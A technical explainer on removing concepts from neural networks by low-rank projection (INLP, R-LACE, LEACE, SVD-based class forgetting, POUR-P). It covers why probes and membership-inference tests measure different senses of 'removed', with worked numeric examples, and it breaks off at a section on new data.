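# Verifying that projection has removed a concept from a model, and the limits of membership inference

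## What it means to remove a concept, and what is being tested

Concept removal means editing a trained neural network so that some property of its inputs, such as a person's gender or the presence of an automobile in a photograph, no longer affects what the network computes. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from language models, gives two reasons to do this, fairness (a classifier should not rely on gender or race) and interpretability (researchers delete a property to see how a model's behaviour changes). Another reason is legal, since Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the deletion of their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that machine-learning researchers often take the article to cover trained models as well as stored records, though that reading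 is still open to debate.

Retraining a large model without the unwanted material takes a lot of compute, so researchers look for ways to edit the finished model. One method that takes little compute is to find the directions in the network's internal representations that carry the concept and project them out. To support the claim that the edit worked, researchers often cite the failure of a membership-inference attack (MIA), a test that tries to tell whether given examples were in the model's training data. How strongly this failure supports the claim depends on what "removed" means, and the word has at least three different meanings.

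### Representations and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. The list a layer computes for a given input is the input's representation at that layer. This list is a vector, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The last step of an image classifier is usually simple. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) write the whole network as f(x) = Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the representation just before the output, and the weights W and offsets b turn it into one score per class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

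A concept can lie along a direction in such a space. The best-known early example is gender in word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed vector. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied vectors of 300 numbers trained on Google News text. In these vectors, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", which suggests that moving in one direction changes a word's gender and leaves the rest of its meaning the same. When they ranked occupations along the direction from "he" to "she", homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and philosopher were at the "he" end.

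Late in training, an image classifier's representations of each class tend to gather around a single direction, and the classifier's weights for that class point the same way. Researchers call this neural collapse. *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) bases a removal method on it. In the ideal case, the C class directions are spread as evenly as possible, and any two have a dot product of −1/(C−1), which is −1/9 for ten classes.

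None of this guarantees that a given concept has a direction. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to the strong form, which covers every feature. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that even classes a flat boundary can separate need not share a consistent direction that an editor could manipulate. Finding a "gender direction" is therefore always a result about one model, one layer and one set of examples.

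### Projecting a direction out

Let v be a vector of length one that points along the concept's direction. The dot product v·x measures how far a representation x extends along v. Projecting v out means subtracting exactly that much:

x becomes x − (v·x)v.

For example, in two dimensions with v = (0.6, 0.8), if the network represents one input as x = (2, 1), then v·x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and the edited representation is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). A second input, with the opposite value of the concept, is at (−0.4, −2.2). Its dot product with v is −2, and the same formula moves it to (0.8, −0.6) as well. The two inputs differed only along v, so any later layer that receives the edited vector receives the same numbers for both.

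Two real photographs that differ in whether they show an automobile usually differ in many other ways too, and some of those differences may still indicate whether an automobile is present after projection removes v. The edit also acts at only one point in the model, so the layers before it are unaffected.

Under the geometry of neural collapse, projection appears to remove a class very cleanly. With four classes, the ideal directions point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. If the unwanted class is at the top corner, flattening the tetrahedron along the vertical axis moves that corner to the centre. The other three corners form an equilateral triangle, with their directions as far apart as three directions can be. Le and colleagues prove the equivalent result for any number of classes.

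### Probes and membership-inference attacks

A probe is a separate classifier trained to predict a concept label (the value of the property in question, such as "is an automobile") from a network's representations while the network stays frozen. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare probes to thermometers placed throughout a model, because they take readings without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the error of their linear probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest block they measured. The later layers made the class easier for a linear probe to predict without adding information about the image, since each layer only transforms the previous layer's output. Similarly, a photograph of a lion and a printout of the file's bytes contain the same information, but a person can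 readily recognize the lion only in the photograph.

A probe's score therefore depends on the probe as well as on the network. A flexible probe can score well by memorising its training examples, which is why some researchers retrain it on random labels as a control (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). A low score can also mislead, because the network may encode the information in terms other than the probe's labels. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes told black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but when the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy at one middle layer reached 99%.

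Membership inference instead tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In the version that Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, an attacker who has a record and can query the model tries to decide whether the model trained on it. The attack works because models often behave differently on examples they trained on, for instance by being more confident. Shokri and colleagues measure only what a model reveals about its training members beyond what it reveals about everybody, which they deliberately set aside. If a model has learned a real correlation between a visible trait and a disease, anyone can use it to draw conclusions about people who never contributed data, and no choice of training sample would prevent that. *Towards Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks* (2018) likewise states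 that the question is whether x was in the dataset, "not about the contents of x".

### Three meanings of "removed"

A person who reports having removed a concept from a model may be making any of these claims:

- Readability: nobody can recover the concept label from the representations.
- Training influence: the examples of the concept no longer affect the model, which is now as it would have been without them.
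- Use: the model no longer acts on the concept when it produces its outputs.

When the concept is an image class, the training-influence claim is about the forget class, which is the class whose influence the editor wants to remove. The rest of the training data is called the retained data.

| Test | Readability | Training influence | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Direct, for the layer and type of probe chosen | Only by comparison with a model that never saw the data | Weak: a readable concept may go unused |
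| MIA | No direct bearing | Direct but partial: can an attacker still recognise the training examples? | No direct bearing |
| Output accuracy | No direct bearing | Only by comparison with a model that never saw the data | Partial: does the model still give the right answer on the inputs tried? |

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) treat both low accuracy on the forget class and a weak membership attack as output-level signals. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) also treats membership inference as an output-level sanity check, and relies on probes and similar measurements to assess what remains inside the model.

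A property can be easy to read from a model's representations even if the model makes little use of it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) showed this in BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A linear probe could tell from BERT's representations whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Projecting out the 36 directions that carried this property only changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.0% to 94.2%. When the word was hidden from the model, the same procedure lowered accuracy by less than one point. Coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) was also easy to read, but removing it lowered word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing an equal number of random directions left it at about 90%.

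Being able to read a concept from a model does not imply that training data influenced the model either. Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to a digit-recognition network before it was trained. The random layers alone reduced the probes' error in classifying digits from 8% to 2%.

It is also easy to change a model's outputs without changing its representations. *Deep Unlearning* (Kodge, Saha and Roy, 2023) mentions two tricks that would make an accuracy test misleading. One sets the offset for the forget class to a large negative number, so that its score is never the highest. The other outputs a random class whenever the network would have answered with the forget class. Both reduce accuracy on the forget class to zero or near it, but leave every representation before the output unchanged. The second trick depends on the network recognising the class, so an accuracy of zero is only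 partial evidence about whether the network still uses the concept.

*LEACE* points out that a model's output cannot contain more information about a concept than its hidden states do. If a representation held no information about gender, later layers could not act on gender unless it reached them by another route. Holding no information means that no classifier of any kind can beat a constant guess. Projection methods usually aim for a weaker condition, linear guardedness, which requires only that no linear probe can do so. Later layers are not linear, so they might use information that a linear probe cannot detect.

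### The retrained reference

Nobody can point to the part of a network that a given picture put there, so training influence has to be judged by comparison. The usual standard is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch by the same procedure on only the retained data. The forget class cannot have influenced this model because it was not in the training data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for edits that meet this standard, and to use other names for refusing, suppressing or overwriting an answer.

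Training involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so retraining yields a spread of possible models. Exact unlearning requires the edited models to have the same distribution as the retrained ones. A common relaxation borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of data protection. For every set S of possible outcomes it requires

Pr[edited model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

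and the same with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the distributions coincide. In practice people compare a few measurements. Yong and colleagues train ten retrained models with different random seeds and check whether an edited model falls within their spread. Their reason is a good one: distance from the original model shows how much an edit changed, and only distance from retrained models shows whether it changed the right things.

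The retrained reference model also determines what counts as a good score, which is not always the lowest possible. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, stress that a retrained model may still get some forgotten examples right because it has generalised from similar ones that remain. They call the removal of particular examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the removal of the whole concept behind them. The two goals coincide if the forget set contains every training example of the concept, as it does when the concept is an entire image class. A classifier retrained without automobiles never predicts "automobile", so the reference would have zero accuracy on that class. It may still compute features, perhaps learned from trucks, that would let a probe identify automobiles. Matching the reference is therefore a standard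 for removing the influence of training examples, and it does not guarantee that a probe can no longer detect the concept.

The standard hardly applies to gender, because gender runs through nearly all the text a language model trains on and there is no separate set of examples to leave out. Bogen and colleagues make the general point that retraining can exclude discrete pieces of data but cannot target patterns that a model infers across many of them. Claims about removing gender are therefore mostly claims about whether gender can be read from the model's representations or whether the model uses it.

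### The case of the missing class

All three claims make sense when the concept is an image class, and an experiment by Kodge and colleagues shows how they get confused with one another. They took a ResNet18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and made each class in turn the forget class. They used a small sample of images to estimate which directions at each layer were used for the forget class and not the others, then changed the weights to suppress those directions. Their edit scales directions down by varying amounts, so it is a softer version of the projection described above. Averaged over the ten choices of forget class, accuracy on that class fell from 94.9% to 0.03%, while accuracy on the retained classes fell by less than a percentage point.

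They then ran a simple MIA that used the model's confidence scores. The attack classified almost none of the forget class's training images as absent from the training data when run against the original model, compared with 95.5% for the edited model and 100% for the retrained reference. Kodge and colleagues take results like these as evidence that the edited model behaves like a retrained one. Gao and colleagues argue that membership inference is not a relevant metric for class forgetting, because it measures privacy for individuals who want their data left out.

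Suppose a network has been edited to forget the class "automobile", and we know only that it almost never answers "automobile" and that a simple attack no longer picks out the automobile pictures it trained on. Neither test measured the network's representations, so a probe on the layer before the output might still find the automobiles.

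## How a low-rank projection removes a concept

A low-rank projection zeroes the part of a representation that lies in a few chosen directions and keeps the rest. Removing a concept this way means choosing which directions to remove, which of the many projections that remove them to use, and where in the network to apply it. Most of the theory comes from work on labelled concepts such as gender, where the aim is linear guardedness, meaning that no linear probe beats a constant guess. People who want an image classifier to forget a class use much of the same linear algebra, but they write the edit into the network's weights. One well-known edit of this kind shrinks directions without removing them.

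### Which directions to remove

One way to find the directions is to train a linear classifier to predict the concept label, then delete the directions the classifier relies on. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method based on this idea, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a concept with two values, a linear classifier scores a representation x by the dot product w·x. The vectors with w·x = 0 make up the classifier's null space. Projecting x onto the null space removes its component along w, so the classifier then gives every input the same score.

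One round is rarely enough, because a new classifier trained on the projected representations can usually find another direction that predicts the label. INLP therefore trains a second classifier, projects out its direction, and repeats this until no new classifier does better than guessing. Each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the successive directions are perpendicular, so all the rounds together are equivalent to a single projection.

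Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, using the 7,500 most male-biased and the 7,500 most female-biased words, as measured along the direction from "he" to "she". A linear classifier initially told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP and to 49.3%, which is chance, after 35. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man", only lowered it to 80.7%. They concluded that gender takes up dozens to hundreds of directions.

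Later work showed that one direction is enough. A dataset of four points, which *LEACE* uses for a related purpose, shows how INLP can remove too much. Two inputs with the concept are at (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and two without it are at (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The second coordinate minus the first is 1 for the inputs with the concept and −1 for the others, so the best linear classifier points along (−1, 1). Projecting out that direction leaves the four points on a line in the order without, with, without, with. A new classifier can still get three of the four right, so INLP runs a second round, which removes the only dimension left and reduces every input to zero.

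Deleting the second coordinate, the direction that joins the two class means (0, 1) and (0, −1), would have been enough to remove the concept. The first coordinate would remain, and inputs with and without the concept would have the same values on it, 1 and −1.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tests a single projection along the difference between the class means, called Mean Projection. In the gender experiments, one such projection guarded against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also disturbed the rest of the space less, in that randomly chosen words kept more of their nearest neighbours. However, INLP did better on a test of stereotyped word associations.

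Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, reached one direction by another route. They set up a game in which one player picks a linear predictor θ to make the prediction error small, and the other picks a projection P that deletes k directions to make it large:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ),

where xₙ is the nth representation and yₙ its concept label. INLP solves only the predictor's half of this game in each round and then deletes the answer. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) accordingly describes INLP as a sequential counterpart of the same game.

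When the predictor is a linear regression, the game's exact solution is for the projection to delete the single direction Xᵀy, the covariance between the representations (the rows of X) and the label. INLP would first delete the direction of the best regression predictor, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The extra factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ corrects for correlations among the coordinates, which helps prediction but turns the direction away from the one along which the class averages differ. In the four-point example, Xᵀy points along the second coordinate, and the corrected direction is (−1, 1).

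Classification has no such formula. The set of projections is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE, which Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead searches a larger set that includes these averages, made up of symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. An eigenvalue of 0 deletes a direction, 1 leaves it unchanged, and anything between shrinks it. The method alternates between small updates to the predictor and to the matrix. On GloVe, the resulting matrix was close to a true projection.

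They then compared the two methods on BERT's representations of short biographies, each labeled with gender and profession. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that predicts profession from the edited representations.

| Edit | Directions removed | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
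| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| Always guess the most common answer | – | 53.5% | 30.0% |

The directions that INLP removed beyond the first therefore mostly did harm. INLP had to remove about a hundred directions to achieve what removing one well-chosen direction did, and it lost seven points of accuracy on profession.

They also ran R-LACE on the raw pixels of small face photographs. For the concept "glasses", removing one direction brought a linear classifier's accuracy to within a percentage point of guessing. The edited pictures all seemed to show dark glasses. A projection removes a concept by making inputs with and without it look alike to a linear classifier, and adding glasses to every face does this as well as removing them would.

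### Why one direction is enough for two classes

*LEACE* contains the theorem that explains these results. Suppose the concept has k possible values, or classes. Let Z be the label written as k numbers, with a 1 for the input's class and 0 for the others, and let Σ_XZ be the cross-covariance matrix, which holds the covariance of every entry of the representation X with every entry of Z. The theorem shows that three conditions are equivalent:

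- The representations linearly guard the label.
- Every class has the same mean representation.
- Σ_XZ is zero.

The second and third conditions are nearly equivalent. The covariance of entry i with class j equals the probability of class j times the gap between entry i's mean within that class and its overall mean. If all the gaps are zero, all the covariances are zero, and the converse holds as long as every class occurs.

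The proof that equal class means imply guardedness uses the convexity of probe training losses such as cross-entropy. For a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss is at least what it would be if we replaced every representation with its class mean. When the class means are equal, this replacement gives the probe the same point for every input, so it can only make a constant prediction. Conversely, if a constant prediction is already the best a linear probe can do under cross-entropy, then no small change in the probe's weights can lower the loss. This condition implies that the class means are equal.

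The theorem determines how many directions must be removed. The differences between the k class means and the overall mean span at most k − 1 directions, so a two-valued concept needs only one removed. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE, the paper's erasure method based on this theorem, removed 17 directions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

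The theorem's guarantee is limited because equal means over a whole dataset do not imply equal means within every part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a set of biographies in which gender is guarded overall, but a classifier can still recover it among the nurses. They dealt with this by training each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

The second limit concerns accuracy, which is not a convex loss. Suppose nine in ten inputs with the concept are at 1 and the rest are at −9, while nine in ten inputs without it are at −1 and the rest are at 9. Both means are 0, so logistic regression can do no better than a constant, but a threshold at zero labels 90% of the inputs correctly. Equal class means therefore do not strictly limit a linear classifier's accuracy, though real representations are probably not this lopsided.

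### Which projection to use

For any edit of the form r(x) = Px + b, the covariance of the edited representation with the label is PΣ_XZ, so the edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero. This condition determines which directions P must delete, but not where P should put the points afterwards.

Concept removal usually uses an orthogonal projection, as in INLP, R-LACE and Mean Projection. This moves each point perpendicularly to the nearest place in the remaining space. An oblique projection, which deletes the same direction but lands in a different space, can move the points less on average. In the four-point example, the orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, and the mean squared distance moved is 2. The first coordinate carries no information about the concept, but it does help to predict the second. If we replace the second coordinate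 with a copy of the first, the points (1, 2) and (1, 0) both move to (1, 1), and the points (−1, 0) and (−1, −2) both move to (−1, −1). The concept is just as unreadable as after the orthogonal projection, but the mean squared distance is only 1.

LEACE finds the best such projection for any dataset:

r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − E[X]).

Here E[X] is the mean representation. W is the whitening transformation, which rescales and rotates the data so that they vary equally in all directions, and W⁺ undoes it. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ. From right to left, the formula centres the representation, whitens it, keeps only the part that correlates with the label, undoes the whitening, and subtracts the result from x. *LEACE* proves that no other affine edit that guards the label changes the representations less, in mean squared distance. The same formula is optimal for every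 distance that comes from an inner product.

For a two-valued concept the formula becomes simpler, provided that the data vary in every direction. Let d be the difference between the class means, m the overall mean, and w the direction of the best linear regression predictor. Then

r(x) = x − [w·(x − m) / (w·d)] d.

The first round of INLP (with a regression as its classifier) deletes w, and Mean Projection deletes d. LEACE uses both. It measures the concept along w, the direction a good predictor would use, and subtracts it along d, the direction in which the means differ. In the four-point example, w is (−1, 1) and d is (0, 2), and the formula gives the copying rule above.

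Of the three methods compared on the BERT biographies (LEACE, INLP and R-LACE), only LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close but took around a hundred times as long. With LEACE, accuracy on profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

An oblique projection can make a vector longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. The LEACE paper applied the formula at every layer, and in some models the representations grew until the computation failed. The paper fixed this by mixing the oblique projection with the orthogonal one. The mixture still removes the concept because both projections send Σ_XZ to zero, and so does any weighted average of them.

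### Where to apply it

The simplest place to apply the projection is just before a classifier's last layer, because that layer is linear. If no linear probe can predict gender from the layer's input, a last layer trained on that input has no linear information about gender to use. Ravfogel and colleagues apply INLP here by freezing the network, projecting the final representation, and retraining only the last layer.

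A projection deep inside a network gives a weaker assurance, since the layers above it are not linear. One response is to project at every layer, which the LEACE paper calls concept scrubbing. The procedure fits and applies a projection at the first layer, then fits the second layer's projection on the representations that result, and so on through the network. Fitting all the projections on the original model would not work reliably, because each edit changes the representations that later layers receive.

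Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 7B, a language model, raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Spectral attribute removal, an orthogonal method, raised it to 3.24, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. *LEACE* attributes the gap between the two methods to the orthogonal one destroying useful information. This is plausible, since both target the same label. It also means that erasure-based measurements of how much a model depends on a concept will vary with the projection used.

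An editor can fold a projection P into the next layer's weights. If that layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix θ, then θ(Px) = (θP)x, so replacing θ with θP applies the projection without changing the network's structure. This changes the layer's output but not the representation that enters it, so anybody who can inspect the model's internal values can still probe that representation for the concept.

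### Writing the edit into weights to forget a class

Kodge and colleagues use the same identity to make an image classifier forget a class. Their problem differs from gender erasure because the classifier must still distinguish the retained classes, which share many features with the forget class. The edit therefore has to preserve the directions that represent those shared features.

Their method starts with a small sample of images, which for CIFAR-10 is 900 from the forget class and 100 from each retained class. They run these through the network and record the input to every layer, separately for the forget class and the retained data. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across its whole input, so they cut that input into filter-sized patches and treat each patch as a vector.

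Next they apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to each collection of vectors. This gives perpendicular basis vectors, ordered by the share s of the collection's variance that each one accounts for. The matrix U_f holds the basis vectors for the forget class, and U_r holds those for the retained data.

Each basis vector then gets an importance score between 0 and 1:

λ = αs / ((α − 1)s + 1).

A larger α gives higher scores. With α = 1, the score equals s. With α = 3, a direction with half the variance (s = 0.5) scores 0.75, and a direction with one per cent (s = 0.01) scores 0.029. The method needs these scores because a complete set of perpendicular basis vectors spans the whole space. Without them, the forget matrix and the retained matrix would both be the identity, and the edit would do nothing.

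With the scores on the diagonals of Λ_f and Λ_r, the method forms two matrices, P_f = U_f Λ_f U_fᵀ and P_r = U_r Λ_r U_rᵀ. The product P_f(I − P_r) picks out what matters to the forget class and takes away what the retained classes also use. The final step multiplies each layer's weights so that the layer behaves as if its input x, written as a row, had first become

x − xP_f(I − P_r).

Sparing the shared directions helps preserve accuracy on the classes that share them. When Kodge and colleagues removed the class "cat" and left dogs out of the retained sample, accuracy on dogs fell by 13.7 points. Leaving out any other class lowered accuracy on that class by at most 1.7 points.

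A grid search chooses the two values of α that maximize the accuracy on retained images multiplied by the error rate on forget-class images. For CIFAR-10, the best values were α = 3 for the forget class and α = 100 for the retained data. This product does not measure whether a probe could still read the class, and once the network stops answering "cat", suppressing a direction further cannot raise the error rate.

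### Why a soft projection destroys no information

With these settings, the fraction of a direction that survives is simplest to calculate when the direction is a basis vector for both the forget class and the retained data. The edit then multiplies the component along it by 1 − λ_f(1 − λ_r), where λ_f and λ_r are the direction's scores for the forget class and the retained data, respectively.

| Share of forget-class variance | Share of retained variance | λ_f | λ_r | Fraction of the component that survives |
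|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.75 | 0 | 25% |
| 30% | 30% | 0.56 | 0.98 | 99% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 75% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.029 | 0 | 97% |

The second row shows that the method protects a shared direction, as intended. The last row is more of a problem, because its direction belongs to the forget class alone and a probe could use it to recognise the class. The edit hardly changes this direction because it carries little variance. Even the most important direction keeps a quarter of its length. A direction disappears only if λ_f is exactly 1 and λ_r is exactly 0.

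An edit like this is a soft projection, which shrinks the components along the chosen directions without setting them to zero. In the earlier example with v = (0.6, 0.8), an exact projection sent the inputs (2, 1) and (−0.4, −2.2) to the same point. A soft projection that leaves a quarter of the component sends them to (1.1, −0.2) and (0.5, −1.0). These points are 1 unit apart, while the inputs were 4 units apart, and multiplying the component along v by four restores the inputs.

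The same holds for the full SVD edit, in any number of dimensions. If every λ is below 1, the matrix P_f shortens every nonzero vector, because its eigenvalues are the forget-class scores. The matrix I − P_r never lengthens a vector, because its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. So for any nonzero x, the edit subtracts a vector shorter than x, and the result cannot be zero. A square matrix that sends no nonzero vector to zero has an inverse, so in exact arithmetic the map I − P_f(I − P_r) by itself destroys no information. The condition on λ holds in practice, because the formula gives exactly 1 only when s = 1, which requires a single direction to carry all the variance.

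An invertible map cannot create linear guardedness either, which requires sending every column of Σ_XZ to zero, because an invertible map sends only zero to zero. If the mean representation of cats differed from that of the other animals before the edit, it still differs afterward. Ravfogel and colleagues had already observed in 2020 that a full-rank map cannot guard anything linearly, for the same reason.

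This argument applies only to the map itself. The edited layer still multiplies by its old weights, which may discard some directions. After the edit they discard slightly different ones, so a particular feature of the forget class could be lost there. Later layers also set negative values to zero, and computers round numbers, so a signal that has become small enough may not get through. These effects could remove information about the class in practice, but they don't follow from the algebra of the edit, so anyone who claims that the class is gone has to show it by measurement.

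Such a mild edit brings accuracy on the forget class to nearly zero because a cat picture is misclassified as soon as its "cat" score falls below its "dog" score. The edit also acts at every layer, so the shrinkage can build up. When Kodge and colleagues left the early layers of one network unedited, accuracy on the forget class rose with each layer they left out.

### An exact projection for one class

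Le and colleagues object that the SVD method has no theoretical guarantee, and POUR-P, their own method, comes with one. It uses a single exact projection. Let w_u be the classifier's weights for the forget class u. POUR-P multiplies the final representation by

P = I − w_u w_uᵀ / ‖w_u‖².

If the weights are not available, the mean representation of the forget class can replace them, because under neural collapse the two point in the same direction. We call the unit vector in that direction v_u. The projection requires no training. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy on the forget class from 95.0% to zero. Accuracy on the retained classes was 95.0%, compared with 94.7% for models retrained without the forget class.

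The guarantee has two parts. First, the classifier is still as good as possible on the retained classes. Their directions end up as far apart as possible, as in the tetrahedron example, and a retrained reference that also reached neural collapse would have the same arrangement, up to a rotation. Second, the projection achieves what Le and colleagues call complete forgetting. Since Pv_u = 0, the forget class's representations now centre on zero. As their spread shrinks to nothing, the scores the classifier gives them for all the retained classes also approach zero, and it predicts each of those classes with equal probability.

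The theorem applies only to large networks trained well past the point of almost no training errors, using cross-entropy loss with weight decay or something similar. It also requires that the classes be of equal size and that each class's representations form a round Gaussian cloud, with the same width for every class. Forgetting is complete only in the limit where that width goes to zero.

Le and colleagues report that the average angle between their classifiers' weight vectors almost exactly matches the ideal, and they take this as evidence that real networks come close enough. This check is weak because the average dot product between weight vectors that have equal length and sum to zero always has the ideal value, however unevenly the vectors are spread. A better check would measure how far individual pairs depart from the average.

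Their experiments outside this setting suggest that the assumptions matter. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, they projected out the text embedding of one ImageNet class at a time. Accuracy fell from 94% to 14% on goldfish and from 94% to 22% on fire salamanders, so the model still recognised some of both. In a network that labels each pixel of a photograph, and whose classes differ greatly in size, removing "cat" worked completely but lowered the average overlap score on the other classes from 77.5 to 70.1.

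Even where the assumptions hold, the projected model differs from a retrained reference on the forget class. The theorem compares the two models only on the retained classes. For the forget class, it guarantees that the projected model guesses uniformly, but retrained classifiers do not seem to do so. When Kodge and colleagues retrained a network without cats, it classified many cat pictures as dogs.

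POUR-P also leaves the network before the projection unchanged, so Le and colleagues do not report scores for how its internal representations changed. Their second version, POUR-D, trains that network on images of the forget class until its own output matches the projected output. On CIFAR-10, POUR-D reduced accuracy on the forget class to 0.4% and lowered accuracy on the retained classes by about two points.

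In the ideal geometry, POUR-P achieves linear guardedness for the yes-or-no label "is an automobile". The ten class directions sum to zero, so the mean of the other nine classes points opposite v_u. The difference between the automobile mean and the mean of the other nine therefore lies along v_u, and deleting v_u is the same as Mean Projection.

The guarantee does not extend to a probe that predicts all ten classes at once. The projected automobiles sit at the centre, with each of the other classes about one unit away. A ten-way linear probe can score each of those nine classes by the dot product with its direction and give "automobile" a constant score of one half. A truck then scores about 1 for "truck", so the probe predicts "truck". An automobile scores 0 for all nine other classes, so the probe predicts "automobile". The probe makes fewer mistakes as the clouds narrow, and none in the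 limit defined in the theorem as complete forgetting. An editor would have to make all ten class means coincide to guard the ten-way label, and the classifier could then no longer tell the retained classes apart.

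## What can still be read after linear removal

A projection can move a class's mean onto the mean of everything else and still leave the class easy to identify. In POUR-P's ideal geometry, for example, a ten-way probe could still identify the projected automobiles. With three classes instead of ten, the whole calculation can be drawn on a circle.

### Three classes on a circle

Suppose a network represents three equally common classes by three points on the unit circle, 120 degrees apart. Class 1 is at (1, 0), class 2 at (−0.5, 0.87) and class 3 at (−0.5, −0.87). To remove class 1, we project out its direction, the first coordinate. This leaves only the second coordinate, x, which is 0 for class 1, 0.87 for class 2 and −0.87 for class 3.

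The mean of x is 0 both for class 1 and for the other two classes combined, so x linearly guards the yes-or-no label "class 1 or not". Logistic regression can do no better than predict a probability of 1/3 for class 1 on every input. Any single cut-off on x that separates class 1 from one neighbour leaves it on the same side as the other, so at most two-thirds of the answers are right, which is no better than always answering "not class 1".

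A linear probe trained on the same x to predict all three classes can give class 1 a constant score of 1, class 2 a score of 2x and class 3 a score of −2x.

| Input | x | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Score for class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 2 | 0.87 | 1 | 1.73 | −1.73 |
| Class 3 | −0.87 | 1 | −1.73 | 1.73 |

The class with the highest score is always the correct one. A yes-or-no probe that uses x² also makes no mistakes, since x² is 0 for class 1 and 0.75 for the others.

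The example is consistent with the theorem about class means, because the three classes still have three different means. The guarantee holds only for one coding of the label, one layer, one distribution of data and one family of probes. In this example, changing either the coding or the probe makes class 1 detectable again.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) analyses a practical version of this problem. Somebody erases gender from a set of representations, trains a linear classifier on them for another task, such as sentiment, and hopes that its predictions no longer depend on gender. If the task has two possible answers, the predictions cannot leak the erased concept under certain assumptions, but with more than two answers they can reveal it completely. On the circle, a three-way classifier whose answers meant "low x", "middle x" and "high x" would reveal class 1 whenever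 it answered "middle x". The *LEACE* paper notes that linear guardedness does not cover reading a concept off another classifier's output probabilities, because that is not a linear operation.

### Equal means and unequal spreads

The probe that squares x works because class 1 sits at the centre and the other classes lie to either side. In real data, a similar signal appears whenever two groups have the same mean but different spreads. Suppose that, after an edit, two equally common groups follow bell curves centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Logistic regression can only return a constant, but a probe that predicts the wider group whenever x is more than 1.57 from zero is right 74% of the time.

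Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how much nonlinear signal LEACE leaves behind. They erased three concepts from the middle-layer representations of 13 language models: gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They then trained a new small neural network to predict the erased concept from each edited set. Across the 39 combinations of model and concept, the network's accuracy was on average about 19 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer. Sycophancy contributed little to this average because linear methods had already largely removed it.

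They next deleted up to two more directions, those along which the groups' covariances differed most, and the probe's average lead fell to about 9 points. Roughly half of the remaining signal therefore came from unequal spread along very few directions, and the rest came from something subtler. When they erased 40 facial attributes, one at a time, from CLIP's image representations, the linear methods left a smaller lead of 4 to 7 points.

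### New data, and groups within the data

LEACE equalises the class means in the sample it was fitted on, so a linear probe trained on that same sample can only return a constant, whatever the representations were like beforehand. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this check provides no evidence about new data.

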